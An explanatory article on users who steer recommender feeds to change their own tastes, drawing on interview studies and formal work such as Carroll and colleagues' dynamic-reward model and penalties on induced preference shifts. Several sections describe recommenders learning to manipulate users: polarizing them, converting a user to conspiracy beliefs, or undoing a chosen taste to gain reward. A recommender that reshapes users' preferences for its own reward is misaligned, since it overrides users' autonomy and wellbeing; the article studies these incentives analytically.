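# Users who steer recommender systems to change their own future preferences

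## How people steer their feeds

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and ranks items for a user, such as videos on TikTok or YouTube, posts on Instagram, songs, news or products. Most recommenders rely largely on behavior. They record what a person clicks, watches, skips or searches for, and use it to predict what she will respond to next. Many users have noticed this, and some now watch one video to the end and skip another mainly to change what they see tomorrow. Steering means acting on a recommender to change what it will show later, either through behavior or through the controls that platforms offer. It is common among young people. Fortune (2026) reported a Harris Poll in which one in three Gen Z users said they have to "train" their algorithm to see what they actually want.

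A few of these people hope that a better feed will also change what they enjoy. Someone who spends her evenings on gossip but wishes she enjoyed lectures can fill her feed with lectures and wait to develop a taste for them. AI researchers have mostly studied such changes as something a system does to its users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences has an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. An induced preference shift (a change in a user's preferences caused by what a recommender shows) then looks like damage to be measured and kept small. It is much less clear how a learning system should respond to a shift that the user intended.

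### The loop

In a 2019 essay on training one's own feed, Jared Tumiel describes a loop in which a platform gathers information about what a user seems to like, makes suggestions and learns from the user's reaction. The platform has no history for a new user, so it starts from people who resemble him. When Tumiel opened a dummy YouTube account with his real age and demographic details, YouTube recommended video games, cars and some local soap operas. He puts this in Bayesian terms, with similar people supplying the prior and each item he engages with updating it.

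When a user clicks on a video, the recommender also uses that click to choose what to show her next. Sometimes she wants to watch a video without changing her feed. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms, mainly Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu (a lifestyle app also known as RedNote), between December 2022 and April 2023. One searched for places to sit an exam and got posts about good-luck rituals, which she did not believe in and which made her anxious. Another finished a single long video and then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to weaken its effect.

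Because clicks train a recommender system, people can click in order to train it. Recommender research divides feedback into explicit, such as a rating or a press of the "Not interested" button, and implicit, such as a view or a pause, from which the system infers what a person likes. Many of the 34 interviewees gave implicit feedback deliberately. Twenty swiped past or ignored posts as a signal to the algorithm, 19 ran searches to bring new material into the feed, 14 clicked on posts for the same purpose, and 12 stopped using the app or switched to another. One talked loudly about a topic near the phone in the hope that the app would pick it up. Li and colleagues call all this intentional implicit feedback. A broader term is strategization, which means choosing clicks, likes or watch time for their effect on later recommendations and not only for the item itself. Cen and co-authors have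 tested it in an experiment.

A log entry is the same whether a user enjoyed a lecture or sat through it to influence her future recommendations, so a recommender that relies only on the log can't distinguish the two cases. If she is trying to acquire a taste for lectures, her log will look like that of someone who already has it.

### Correction, restraint and acquisition

People steer for at least three reasons, which call for different things from the system.

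The most common kind of steering is correction, in which users try to change the recommender's picture of their tastes while the tastes themselves stay the same. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 TikTok users at Californian colleges in 2021 for *The Algorithmic Crystal*. One complained that her Instagram page was still full of Disney, which she had loved at sixteen, whatever she now liked or clicked. A participant in the study by Li and colleagues kept seeing merchandise for a volleyball anime after she had moved on to another series and searched for the new one. Both women's tastes had changed before they began steering. Twenty-three of the 34 Chinese interviewees steered to make recommendations more relevant, which is mostly correction, and a recommender that inferred their tastes better would serve them well.

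A recommender may be right about a taste that the user would rather not indulge. A few of the students whom Lee and colleagues interviewed felt this tension between how they behaved and the kind of person they wanted to be. They thought the algorithm's picture of them was accurate, but they disliked what it showed, such as a taste for snack foods. *Recommended Selves* (2026) takes a similar case from Schuster and Lazar, in which a reader falls for celebrity clickbait but would prefer not to, because she cares about her time and about accurate and important information. Philosophers distinguish first-order preferences, such as preferring one video to another, from second-order preferences, which concern what preferences to have, such as wanting to enjoy lectures more than gossip. Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on the idea of second-order preferences. *Recommended Selves* contends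 that current recommenders cannot track them because they rely on behavior, and nobody can infer such preferences from behavior; a better system would almost certainly have to ask users.

A wish to limit one's own use of an app can be weaker than the appeal of a good feed. Three of Li and colleagues' interviewees switched personalization off, some over privacy and some to avoid addiction, but all three switched it back on because they found the unpersonalized feed dull. One who had acted out of concern for his privacy noticed that his use of the app dropped sharply without personalization, and he turned it back on because nothing in the app appealed to him any more.

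Acquisition is steering toward a taste that one lacks. A person who wants to love lectures will usually also have to restrain her appetite for gossip, and she may have to correct an outdated record. In correction, the recommender is wrong about the user's present tastes, and in restraint, two preferences she already has are in conflict. In acquisition, she does not yet have the first-order preference that she wants the system to serve, so a recommender that modeled her current enjoyment perfectly would not recommend lectures.

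Acquiring a preference through a feed may not count as self-development. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes self-development as a voluntary or self-initiated change in preferences through gathering knowledge or experience, and manipulation as a deliberate change by an outside party without the target's permission. A steered feed fits neither description exactly. The user starts the change and permits it, but the software that selects the experiences belongs to a company with its own aims.

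### Tumiel's essay

Tumiel's essay is an early statement of acquisition as a program. He argues that recommendation algorithms are here to stay, and that a user's feed reflects her because they model her from her own behavior and that of people like her. Left alone, this loop makes the feed worse. A person clicks on a cat video with a shouting caption, the system predicts that she wants more of the same, and she watches what it recommends, which makes the prediction look more accurate. He thinks the same loop can also improve the feed. If the user acts so that it reflects her at her best, it becomes aspirational and self-fulfilling, because better content will shape her into a better person, who will then want better content.

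A feed can be aspirational if the recommender responds to deliberate behavior, and it is self-fulfilling if the user's tastes follow what she sees. The two claims need different evidence. Tumiel supports the first a little with a recording of several YouTube accounts in one browser, which show visibly different recommendations. For the second, he offers only sayings such as "you are what you eat".

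The plan also depends on users and platforms having overlapping interests. Platforms optimize for time on the site and clicks on advertisements, and Tumiel thinks users can turn this to their own ends only because they can watch useful things while spending time on the site. The method can't help when users would do better to close the app and go for a walk. Tumiel says that getting away from the platforms is a separate and important project.

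He advises users to start by choosing a direction, meaning the aspect of themselves that they want to improve. It can be quite general, since the recommender will find the specifics. The next step is to open a new account for that purpose alone. He made one for machine learning and mathematics, and set up his browser to keep its login separate from his everyday YouTube account. Users who would rather keep their old account can clear its history instead, by keyword or by period. After that, he advises engaging only with items that fit the direction. He also recommends browser extensions that block sidebars and end-of-video suggestions, where users are most likely to break their resolution.

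Using a separate account is clever because it keeps the user's lapses out of the data the aspirational feed learns from. But it also splits one person into two profiles, and the everyday one continues as before. Tumiel's case is also a mild one, since he already wanted to learn more mathematics and may well have liked it already. He could have been looking for good material as much as a new taste.

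### What interviews with steerers add

In most of the recorded cases, it is also unclear whether people were trying to change their tastes or serve the ones they had. Li and colleagues sorted their participants' reasons for customizing a feed into four: relevance, diversity (18 participants), less inappropriate content (11) and privacy (2). None of these is a wish to change one's own tastes. The closest case is a man who deliberately spent more time on videos about snowboarding, a new interest, than on videos about badminton, an old one. He may not have known whether he was feeding a taste or forming it. The people who steered for diversity also come close, since many of them feared that the feed was narrowing them. One said that phones used to follow our minds and now our minds follow our phones. The interviewers asked about managing content, which may partly explain why participants didn't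 talk about changing themselves.

Other examples are similarly mixed. One of Lee and colleagues' students noticed during the Black Lives Matter protests that her feed showed mostly white people, and began liking videos by Black creators to change it. Media Drum World's *Bloomscrolling* (2026) reports on young TikTok users who retrain their feeds toward art, animals and calm. The only practitioner it names is the author Lucy Bloom, who deleted her Instagram account, started again and followed only artists. She says that this has made her calmer and more driven, and in *From Doom Scroll to Bloom Scroll* she notes that even her advertisements are now for paint and for residencies in the south of France. This is good evidence that her feed changed, but it is harder to say whether her tastes did.

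For a master's dissertation, *The Bidirectional Domestication Game*, Dong (2025) surveyed 280 users of Xiaohongshu, where people talk about "raising" an account as they would an animal. Heavier users and those who felt they understood the algorithm reported more steering. Satisfied users reported using evasive tactics more than dissatisfied users did, the opposite of what Dong expected. Because the survey collected self-reports only once, it can't show whether steering makes people satisfied or satisfied people are more likely to steer.

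*Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven design workshops held in 2024, in which 21 people with depression, anxiety or PTSD described their feeds. The participants could not clearly connect what they did in the app with the changes that followed in the feed or with how they felt afterwards. The group is small and unrepresentative, though people without a diagnosis presumably face the same opaque interface. This is a serious problem for someone trying to acquire a new preference through a feed, because she has no way to tell whether the feed is responding to her actions or whether her preferences are changing in response to the feed.

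One remedy is to let people say what they want. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a prototype in which users describe the feed they would like in ordinary language. Fifteen people tried it for several weeks. They were relieved not to have to curate their behavior for an opaque algorithm, and some used the prototype to broaden their horizons, but they found writing the instructions an effort. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) had already pointed out that a profile in words can include what a person would like to see in future, as distinct from her past behavior. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024), a survey of socially useful recommenders, describes a proposed class of systems for "self-actualization", which would help people develop and understand their own tastes. It stresses that such systems would have to involve the user actively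 and not just interpret her clicks. A stated aim avoids the ambiguity of logged behavior, but it leaves open how much authority the statement should have when the user's behavior contradicts it.

### A formal language for changing preferences

Stating that problem exactly requires a model in which preferences can change. The usual model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a single reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. For a recommender, the action is the item it shows, and the reward is usually some measure of engagement.

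Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to include a person whose preferences can change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of world states and A the set of actions, as before. Θ is the set of what they call cognitive states, each written θ, which include everything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Here θ means her preference state, the tastes by which she values items at a given time. Under the transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), an action can change both the world and the person. Each preference state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same item at the same moment can score high under one preference state and low under another.

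"Maximize the user's reward" is an incomplete instruction when the user's preferences can change. An invented example shows how much depends on the way it is completed. Suppose a recommender shows Ana one item each evening, either gossip or a lecture, for ten evenings. She starts in a gossip-loving state, in which she values gossip at 5 and a lecture at 1. In her lecture-loving state, these values are reversed. Whichever item she sees one evening becomes the kind she loves the next. People do not change this fast, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic short.

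| Who judges the ten evenings | All gossip | All lectures |
|---|---|---|
| The gossip-loving Ana | 50 | 10 |
| The lecture-loving Ana | 10 | 50 |
| Whichever Ana is present each evening | 50 | 46 |

The two fixed judges disagree. Carroll and colleagues call a policy optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total under R_θ, and they call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every preference state that the person could reach. Ana's problem is normatively ambiguous. Scoring each evening by the preferences Ana has that evening favors gossip by four points, which is the enjoyment she loses by starting with one dull lecture. If the lecture lover's enjoyment were 6 instead of 5, lectures would win by 55 to 50. This method is therefore less neutral than it looks, because its result depends on comparing how much two different versions of Ana enjoy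 themselves.

The mathematics also can't determine whether a change is welcome. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The original Bob would want it never to do so, even if he later became a believer, while Bob the believer would want it always to do so. Most people immediately side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same structure and numbers can describe other situations, in some of which the influence seems desirable. If the system exposed Bob to lectures instead, he might be grateful. If the same structure fits both cases, the difference between Bob's corruption and Ana's education must come from outside it. One obvious candidate is that Ana asked for the change.

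A person's wish to have different preferences can be expressed in the utility function U that Carroll and colleagues allow over whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of world states, actions and preference states. U can reward or penalize the path her preferences take. This path is her preference trajectory, and it is a chosen trajectory if she has deliberately set out to follow it. The wish can't be expressed in their reward function R_θ, which scores a step by the world state, the action and the next world state, but not by her next preference state. Someone has to choose U, and that choice is a moral one. Once it is made, the problem is again an ordinary one with a definite best policy.

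A recommender could respond to Ana's changing preferences in four ways. First, it could serve whatever she prefers at each moment, lectures when she wants lectures and gossip when she wants gossip, without taking a view on whom she should become. Second, it could treat the shifts it induces as a harm and penalize them, keeping her near her starting tastes or near the baseline, which is how her preferences would have developed without the recommender. This risks lock-in, where the system holds her to earlier preferences after she has reason to leave them. Third, it could defer to her second-order preference and help her along the trajectory she chose, even on evenings when she would rather have gossip. Fourth, it could do this only while certain conditions hold, for instance that she understood what she was asking for and can still call it off.

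## Serving what the user wants at each moment

A recommender that serves whatever Ana prefers at each moment leaves her development to her. The platform then doesn't have to rank people's tastes, which is hard to do well even in simple cases. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired. When she has energy, she wants them, even for the times when she is tired. Many people would side with the energetic Diana, but the tired one may have good reasons to be left alone, and the numbers in her case are the same as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

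The policy also needs no theory of a person's true self. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify that self in practice. Software would have to infer a person's preferences from biased and inconsistent choices, which has been proven impossible in general without assumptions about the biases. The alternative is to ask the person when she is free of bias, but the philosopher Roderick Firth thought such an ideal observer would have to be omniscient.

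Finally, a recommender that goes by present tastes can't keep serving people's old ones. It would have given the student whose Instagram page was still full of the Disney she had loved at sixteen little reason to complain. On this view, steering needs no special treatment either. If Ana's lectures change her tastes, the recommender adjusts to the new ones, just as it would if a friend or a book had changed them.

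### Real-time reward

The obvious way to make this policy precise is to score each step by the preferences the user has at that step, and add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Here θₜ is the user's preference state at step t, and H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. The last row of Ana's table in the previous section used this method.

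Reinforcement learning trains a recommender by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can. Recommenders trained this way come close to maximizing real-time reward without anyone having chosen that objective. If the reward is clicks, the user clicks at step t with the preferences she has then, θₜ, so the total adds up judgments made under her preferences at each moment. The match is only approximate, and it assumes that a user's history reveals her preference state well enough and that people in the same state respond to recommendations in the same way. It also treats clicks as a measure of what she values, which Kleinberg and co-authors dispute with a model of users whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences.

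A system can exploit changes in preferences without representing preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because he saw his friends in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but they will probably respond differently to an article about federal politics. A causal model therefore has to include the users' hidden interests. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the interests that follow, because what people read can change what interests them. Recommendations can then affect later clicks by changing users' interests, and a system that maximizes total clicks can learn to exploit this effect.

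Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They tested for it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action. In their simulation of political recommendations, the algorithm consistently learned to polarize users early, because recommending content that matched their new views then succeeded more reliably. The simulation is small, and the researchers built the mechanism of opinion change into it. The result is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm will find such a mechanism where one exists, but it doesn't show how strong the mechanism is in real people.

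Some tastes are also worth more to a platform than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest this may be because more content is available for one taste, or because a strong taste produces more engagement than a mild one. They also point out that engagement metrics don't account for the change itself, so a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still score well as long as she stayed engaged.

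### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues (2024) use Bob's case to show where real-time reward can lead. At each step, the system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Bob originally scores conspiracy theories at −100 and inaction at 10. As a believer, he scores them at 100 and inaction at −100. Showing him conspiracy theories makes him a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

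| Horizon | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob increases the system's total reward if the horizon is longer than two steps. The system loses 100 once, when the original Bob objects. After that, his preferences have changed and he no longer objects, so the system gains 100 at every later step.

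Theorem 1 in the same paper generalizes this to finite problems without randomness in which the user has two possible preference states. She starts in one, and the system can move her to the other only by taking a particular action in a reachable state. She can never move back. Suppose that after the move some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step than any policy that never moves her. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward will move her. Moving her reduces reward only once, so however large the reduction is, its effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows.

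These conditions are strict. Real tastes change with some randomness and can change back, and even Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers whenever the system does nothing. But the same reasoning applies to him, since it mainly requires that one set of tastes yields more reward than another.

The theorem doesn't imply that influence is bad. If the lecture-loving Ana's enjoyment of lectures were 6, a system that planned at least six evenings ahead would start her on lectures. She would get the change she wanted, but not because she wanted it. If her enjoyment were 5, the system would not help her change, however far ahead it planned and however much she wanted to.

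A defender of real-time reward could accept all of this and still argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob the believer gains more than the original Bob loses, so denying him that gain would be paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument adds up well-being over time and puts the scores of different selves on one scale, and that philosophers dispute both steps. Letting the original Bob object more strongly when the horizon is longer doesn't help, because the believer could then raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep raising their scores forever.

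Real-time reward is harder to defend in another of their examples. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After the influence she is more enthusiastic about everything, and scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both of her selves would rather the system left her alone. Yet over ten steps, influencing her at every step but the last earns 185, while leaving her alone earns 50, because influence keeps her in the state where she gives higher scores. This is a serious problem for the claim that real-time reward takes no side, since maximizing it here goes against what both selves prefer.

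Final reward makes this worse. It scores every step by the preferences the user has at the end, on the theory that people come to understand what was good for them. This ignores what the earlier selves thought, so the system is free to produce a self that approves, though the method seems to suit someone like Ana, who expects to be glad of the dull first lecture. Under final reward, influencing Bob scores higher than inaction even at a horizon of one step, because the believer scores the influence at 100 and the original Bob scores inaction at only 10.

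### Looking only one step ahead

In Bob's case, real-time reward goes wrong because the system plans ahead, accepting a lower reward today to turn Bob into someone who yields more reward later. Myopic reward removes this incentive. It is real-time reward with a horizon of one, so the system picks whatever scores best under θₜ now. Such a system would have no reason to change the original Bob, but it would keep showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believed them.

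Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examine myopia as a way of hiding incentives to change users. They call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though it were absent, even though changing users would improve its performance. They also distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them, and often favor the former because it leaves room for changes that come from good arguments or evidence. This is the most attractive version of the view for someone who steers her feed, because the recommender would neither push her anywhere nor hold her back.

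A recommender that serves only what the user wants at each moment is hard to build. Krueger and colleagues tested learners meant to maximize only their present reward, in a game where each learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that considers only its present reward should therefore defect, and simple learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although every learner was still trained on present reward alone, because the selection process favored learners whose earlier moves had raised their current rewards. A platform that tests several versions of its recommender and keeps the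 one with the best monthly figures applies a similar kind of selection.

Even without selection, Q-learning set to ignore all future reward kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so it was often cooperating when it received the benefits of having cooperated before.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article on a topic always increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, but users' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically ended with one type of user dominating the platform. A more uniform group of users is also easier to predict, and a user with unusual aims might be one of those who leave. The extra drift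 appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that weaker systems could not use drift to improve their predictions.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among different copies of the environment, so that none stays in one copy long enough to benefit from its own influence. It worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Many real systems also combine a myopic rule with a long-term measure. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by their predicted effect on the watch time of the whole session. Such a system picks one video at a time, but the prediction depends on everything that follows, including the system's own later choices. The system then retrains on the resulting data and picks again. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle converges on the policy that full reinforcement learning would find.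 Real platforms may not converge this way, because users change and other software filters and reorders the results. Still, although Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most deployed recommenders were myopic, a myopic recommender trained on a long-term measure may learn to optimize for the long term.

### Clickbait and the length of the horizon

Even a truly myopic system can change people for the worse. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait brings a higher immediate reward than honest news, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and she then gets less from them. A system that considers only the next click chooses clickbait for any user who still trusts it. A system with a longer horizon takes the later loss into account, so it shows news until the final step, then switches to clickbait because there are no later recommendations to affect. Carroll and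 colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons.

So a longer horizon made things worse for Bob but better for the news reader. Carroll and colleagues explain this by separating three effects. A longer horizon lets a system use kinds of influence that take time, such as teaching someone a difficult idea or slowly changing her tastes. It also gives the system more time to make up for the initial losses from its influence, as in Bob's case. And it lets the system account for long-term losses that a shorter horizon would leave out, as with clickbait.

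All three effects appear in one example from their appendix. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence takes two steps to work and loses 10 at each. It then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, and the returns eventually become negative.

| Horizon | Influence | Doing nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | – | 1 | The system can't yet change the user |
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 | Influence is possible but doesn't pay |
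| 6 steps | 10 | 6 | Influence pays |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 | Influence still pays |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 | The long-run costs outweigh the gains |

For this kind of influence, a designer could avoid the problem by having the system plan either fewer than six steps ahead or more than fifteen. But a real platform can influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds. A horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for the system to learn how to make the app addictive. Myopia isn't a safe default either. In the 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues, simulated users' preferences also shifted under a myopic recommender, though less than under one that planned ahead.

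### What a steering user gets

Serving what the user wants at each moment suits users who only want to correct the recommender's estimate of their preferences. It works less well for Ana, because a myopic recommender will show her gossip every evening for as long as she prefers it. If she wants to change, she has to find the first lecture herself and sit through it. In the simplified example, one evening of this is enough for the recommender to start serving lectures.

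Suppose that on the fifth evening she is tired and looks up some gossip. By the sixth she loves gossip again, and the recommender adapts to this change as readily as it did to the first. It has no record that the first change was deliberate and the second was a lapse. Real tastes change more slowly than in this example, and a single click has less effect, but a recommender that learns from behavior will still learn from both deliberate choices and lapses. Lapses are likely to be most frequent at the beginning, while the lectures are still dull, and they will all go into the data unless she keeps a separate account, as Tumiel did.

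A recommender that plans ahead may change a user's preferences as well as follow them. Suppose Ana gets 6 units of enjoyment from an evening of gossip when she loves gossip, but only 5 from an evening of lectures when she loves lectures. She has worked her way to a love of lectures, and six evenings remain. The recommender earns 30 if it keeps serving lectures. If it switches to gossip, it earns 31, with 1 from the first evening, when she no longer likes gossip, and 6 from each of the next five, when she likes it again. Real-time reward therefore favors undoing her work.

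## Penalizing shifts in preference

In the last example, turning Ana back toward gossip gave the recommender more real-time reward because changing her tastes lowered that reward for only one dull evening. A designer could penalize the recommender for moving people away from the tastes they started with, or from those they would have developed without it.

Carroll and three colleagues proposed such a penalty in 2022 and tested it on simulated users. Three of the four also helped write the 2024 paper on changing reward functions, which contains some of the strongest objections to the penalty.

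### The case for caution

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how easily a recommender can raise its ratings by changing the user instead of finding better items. They represent a user's tastes and each item as arrows of length one, p and q. Her rating of an item is the product p · q, which is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Each recommendation then shifts her tastes:

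pₜ₊₁ ∝ pₜ + η (pₜ · qₜ) qₜ

Here η sets how impressionable she is, and ∝ means the result is rescaled to length one. Her preferences move toward items she likes and away from items she dislikes.

Suppose a recommender repeatedly shows a user the same item, and she is almost indifferent to it at first, with a rating of 0.1. If η is 0.1, her rating reaches 0.56 after 20 showings and 0.98 after 40. Dean and Morgenstern prove that her tastes would converge on any item she likes even slightly if the recommender kept showing it, and that the total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed bound however long this goes on. Maximizing ratings is therefore almost trivial in this setting. The recommender would get excellent ratings without having learned anything about her except that she didn't dislike the item.

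Real users are harder to please than those in the model, which leaves out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users tire quickly of very similar content. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that high ratings show a recommender found what its users wanted.

Rewarding only the good changes would be better, but then someone has to say which changes are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call this an "unenviable task". There may be no ethical ranking of people's political views, for example, and even if there were, it might be wrong to build it into software. Where a ranking does exist, we may not trust a system's designers to describe it correctly.

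In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed listing a few kinds of preference change that seem unlikely to be harmful and treating large departures from them as suspect, which avoids having to define harmful change. The case for this approach rests mostly on incentives, and at the time nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have on people's preferences in practice.

### Learning how preferences move

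The method's first step, before a new recommender reaches any users, is to train a model that estimates how users' preferences develop. The model learns from the platform's existing logs, which record each slate (the list of items shown to a user) and the item the user chose from it.

Preferences don't appear in the logs, so the method needs an assumption about how they lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one:

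P(xₜ = x | sₜ, uₜ) ∝ P(sₜ = x) · exp(β x · uₜ)

In this formula, uₜ is the user's preference state as a vector, sₜ is the slate and xₜ is the item she picks. She is more likely to pick an item x if its share of the slate, P(sₜ = x), or its value to her, x · uₜ, is higher. The number β sets how consistently she picks what she values.

A neural network takes in the slates and choices so far and produces a belief about her next preference state, which is a probability for each state she might be in. Combining this belief with the choice rule gives a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate:

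P(xₜ₊₁ | history, sₜ₊₁) = Σ P(xₜ₊₁ | u, sₜ₊₁) · P(u | history), summed over preference states u

The log records what the user chose, so training can correct the network when it predicts poorly. To predict choices well over time, the network has to track how the user's preferences change, even though nobody has labeled them.

The second step is to simulate the new recommender. The program starts from a user's real history, draws a slate from the new recommender, draws a choice from the model, adds both to the history and repeats. Many runs give a distribution of the preferences the user might later have under the new recommender, which nobody has deployed.

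Existing users have already used the old recommender, which may have changed their preferences. The researchers therefore trained further models to estimate a user's initial preferences from her later behavior and to simulate how those preferences would have developed if she had used a different recommender from the start.

The weak point is the choice rule, which assumes that people pick what they value at that moment. A user who clicks on a lecture to train her feed breaks that assumption. A platform could notice a badly wrong choice rule, because such a rule tends to predict choices badly. But different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices, so the platform may not be able to tell from its logs alone which belief is right.

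### Measuring distance from safe shifts

The third step is to compare the simulated preferences with a safe shift, meaning a way of developing that the designers trust. Carroll and colleagues define the distance between the two as

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ^π − xₜ · uₜ^safe], summed over time steps t

Here π is the recommender, and xₜ is the item the user picks under it. The first product is the value of that item given the preferences she has developed under π. The second is the value the same item would have had if her preferences had followed the safe shift. The distance is large if she now enjoys things she would otherwise have disliked.

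The paper uses two safe shifts. In the first, the user's preferences don't change, so uₜ^safe is always u₀, her initial preferences. The second uses what the researchers call natural preference shifts, u^rnd, which are the preferences she would develop if a random recommender chose her slates.

The last step is to train the new recommender on engagement minus both distances:

Σ E[xₜ · uₜ^π] − ν₁ D(u^π, u₀) − ν₂ D(u^π, u^rnd)

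The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much each distance matters. Both distances contain the engagement term, so the formula simplifies. If the weights add up to less than one, maximizing it is the same as maximizing

Σ E[xₜ · uₜ^π + ν₁′ xₜ · u₀ + ν₂′ xₜ · uₜ^rnd]

with ν₁′ = ν₁ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂), and likewise for ν₂′. The experiments gave all three terms equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. In effect, three versions of the user score each item: the one who receives it, the one who first joined the platform, and the one who would have developed under random slates.

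In Bob's case, showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps earned 800 in real-time reward, and doing nothing earned 100. The original Bob would score the ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000. If the baseline is doing nothing, his preferences would not have changed, so the third version of him gives the same score. Adding the three scores gives −1,200 for conspiracy theories and 300 for doing nothing, so the system no longer gains by converting him.

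The distance compares values only for items a person picked, so it doesn't directly measure how much she has changed. If she developed a passion for opera and the recommender never showed her any, the passion itself would add nothing to the distance.

### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. To check their estimates, they needed to know the users' true preferences, which nobody can observe in a real person.

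Each taste and each item was a direction on a circle. A user at 130 degrees most enjoyed items at 130 degrees and most disliked items on the opposite side. Users started near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. Their preferences then changed according to an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes.

Carroll and colleagues also built in two regions that attract users, around 80 and 270 degrees. People choose more consistently there, so a recommender can get more engagement from them, especially at 270. The researchers deliberately gave the recommender this incentive to move people, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will have it.

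The user model was trained and checked on 10,000 generated interaction histories of ten steps each. Under a random recommender, users' tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted toward 80 degrees. Reinforcement learning for engagement alone drove tastes strongly toward the other region and concentrated them there.

The table gives the main results, averaged over 1,000 simulated trajectories. Here the recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves, and the researchers scored them using the users' true dynamics.

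| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized reinforcement learning got the most engagement, from items whose value was slightly negative by the users' initial preferences. Adding the penalty raised that value from −0.08 to 6.21 and the sum from 6.33 to 16.05, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company that depends on engagement would probably consider large.

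The higher sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalized recommender was trained on that sum. The result shows that training can reduce the measured shifts, but it can't show that users are better off, because the simulation has no separate measure of their well-being. The other evidence is a visual comparison, in which users' preferences under the penalized recommender stayed closer to the two safe shifts.

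The last row also gives reason for caution, because the items were worth 6.21 by the users' initial preferences but only 5.28 by the preferences they had when they received them. Their tastes had shifted somewhat, and the recommender was serving their earlier preferences better than their current ones.

A real platform would not know how its users' preferences actually change, so the researchers repeated the comparison using their learned model. A penalized recommender trained entirely on simulated choices still scored 15.52 on the true sum, against 3.36 for an unpenalized one. The learned model was less reliable for evaluation. It gave the original unpenalized system a sum of 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33, and a value under natural shifts of 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. The penalized system still scored higher on these estimates, but a platform relying on them would have underestimated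 the damage done by the unpenalized one.

### What counts as natural change

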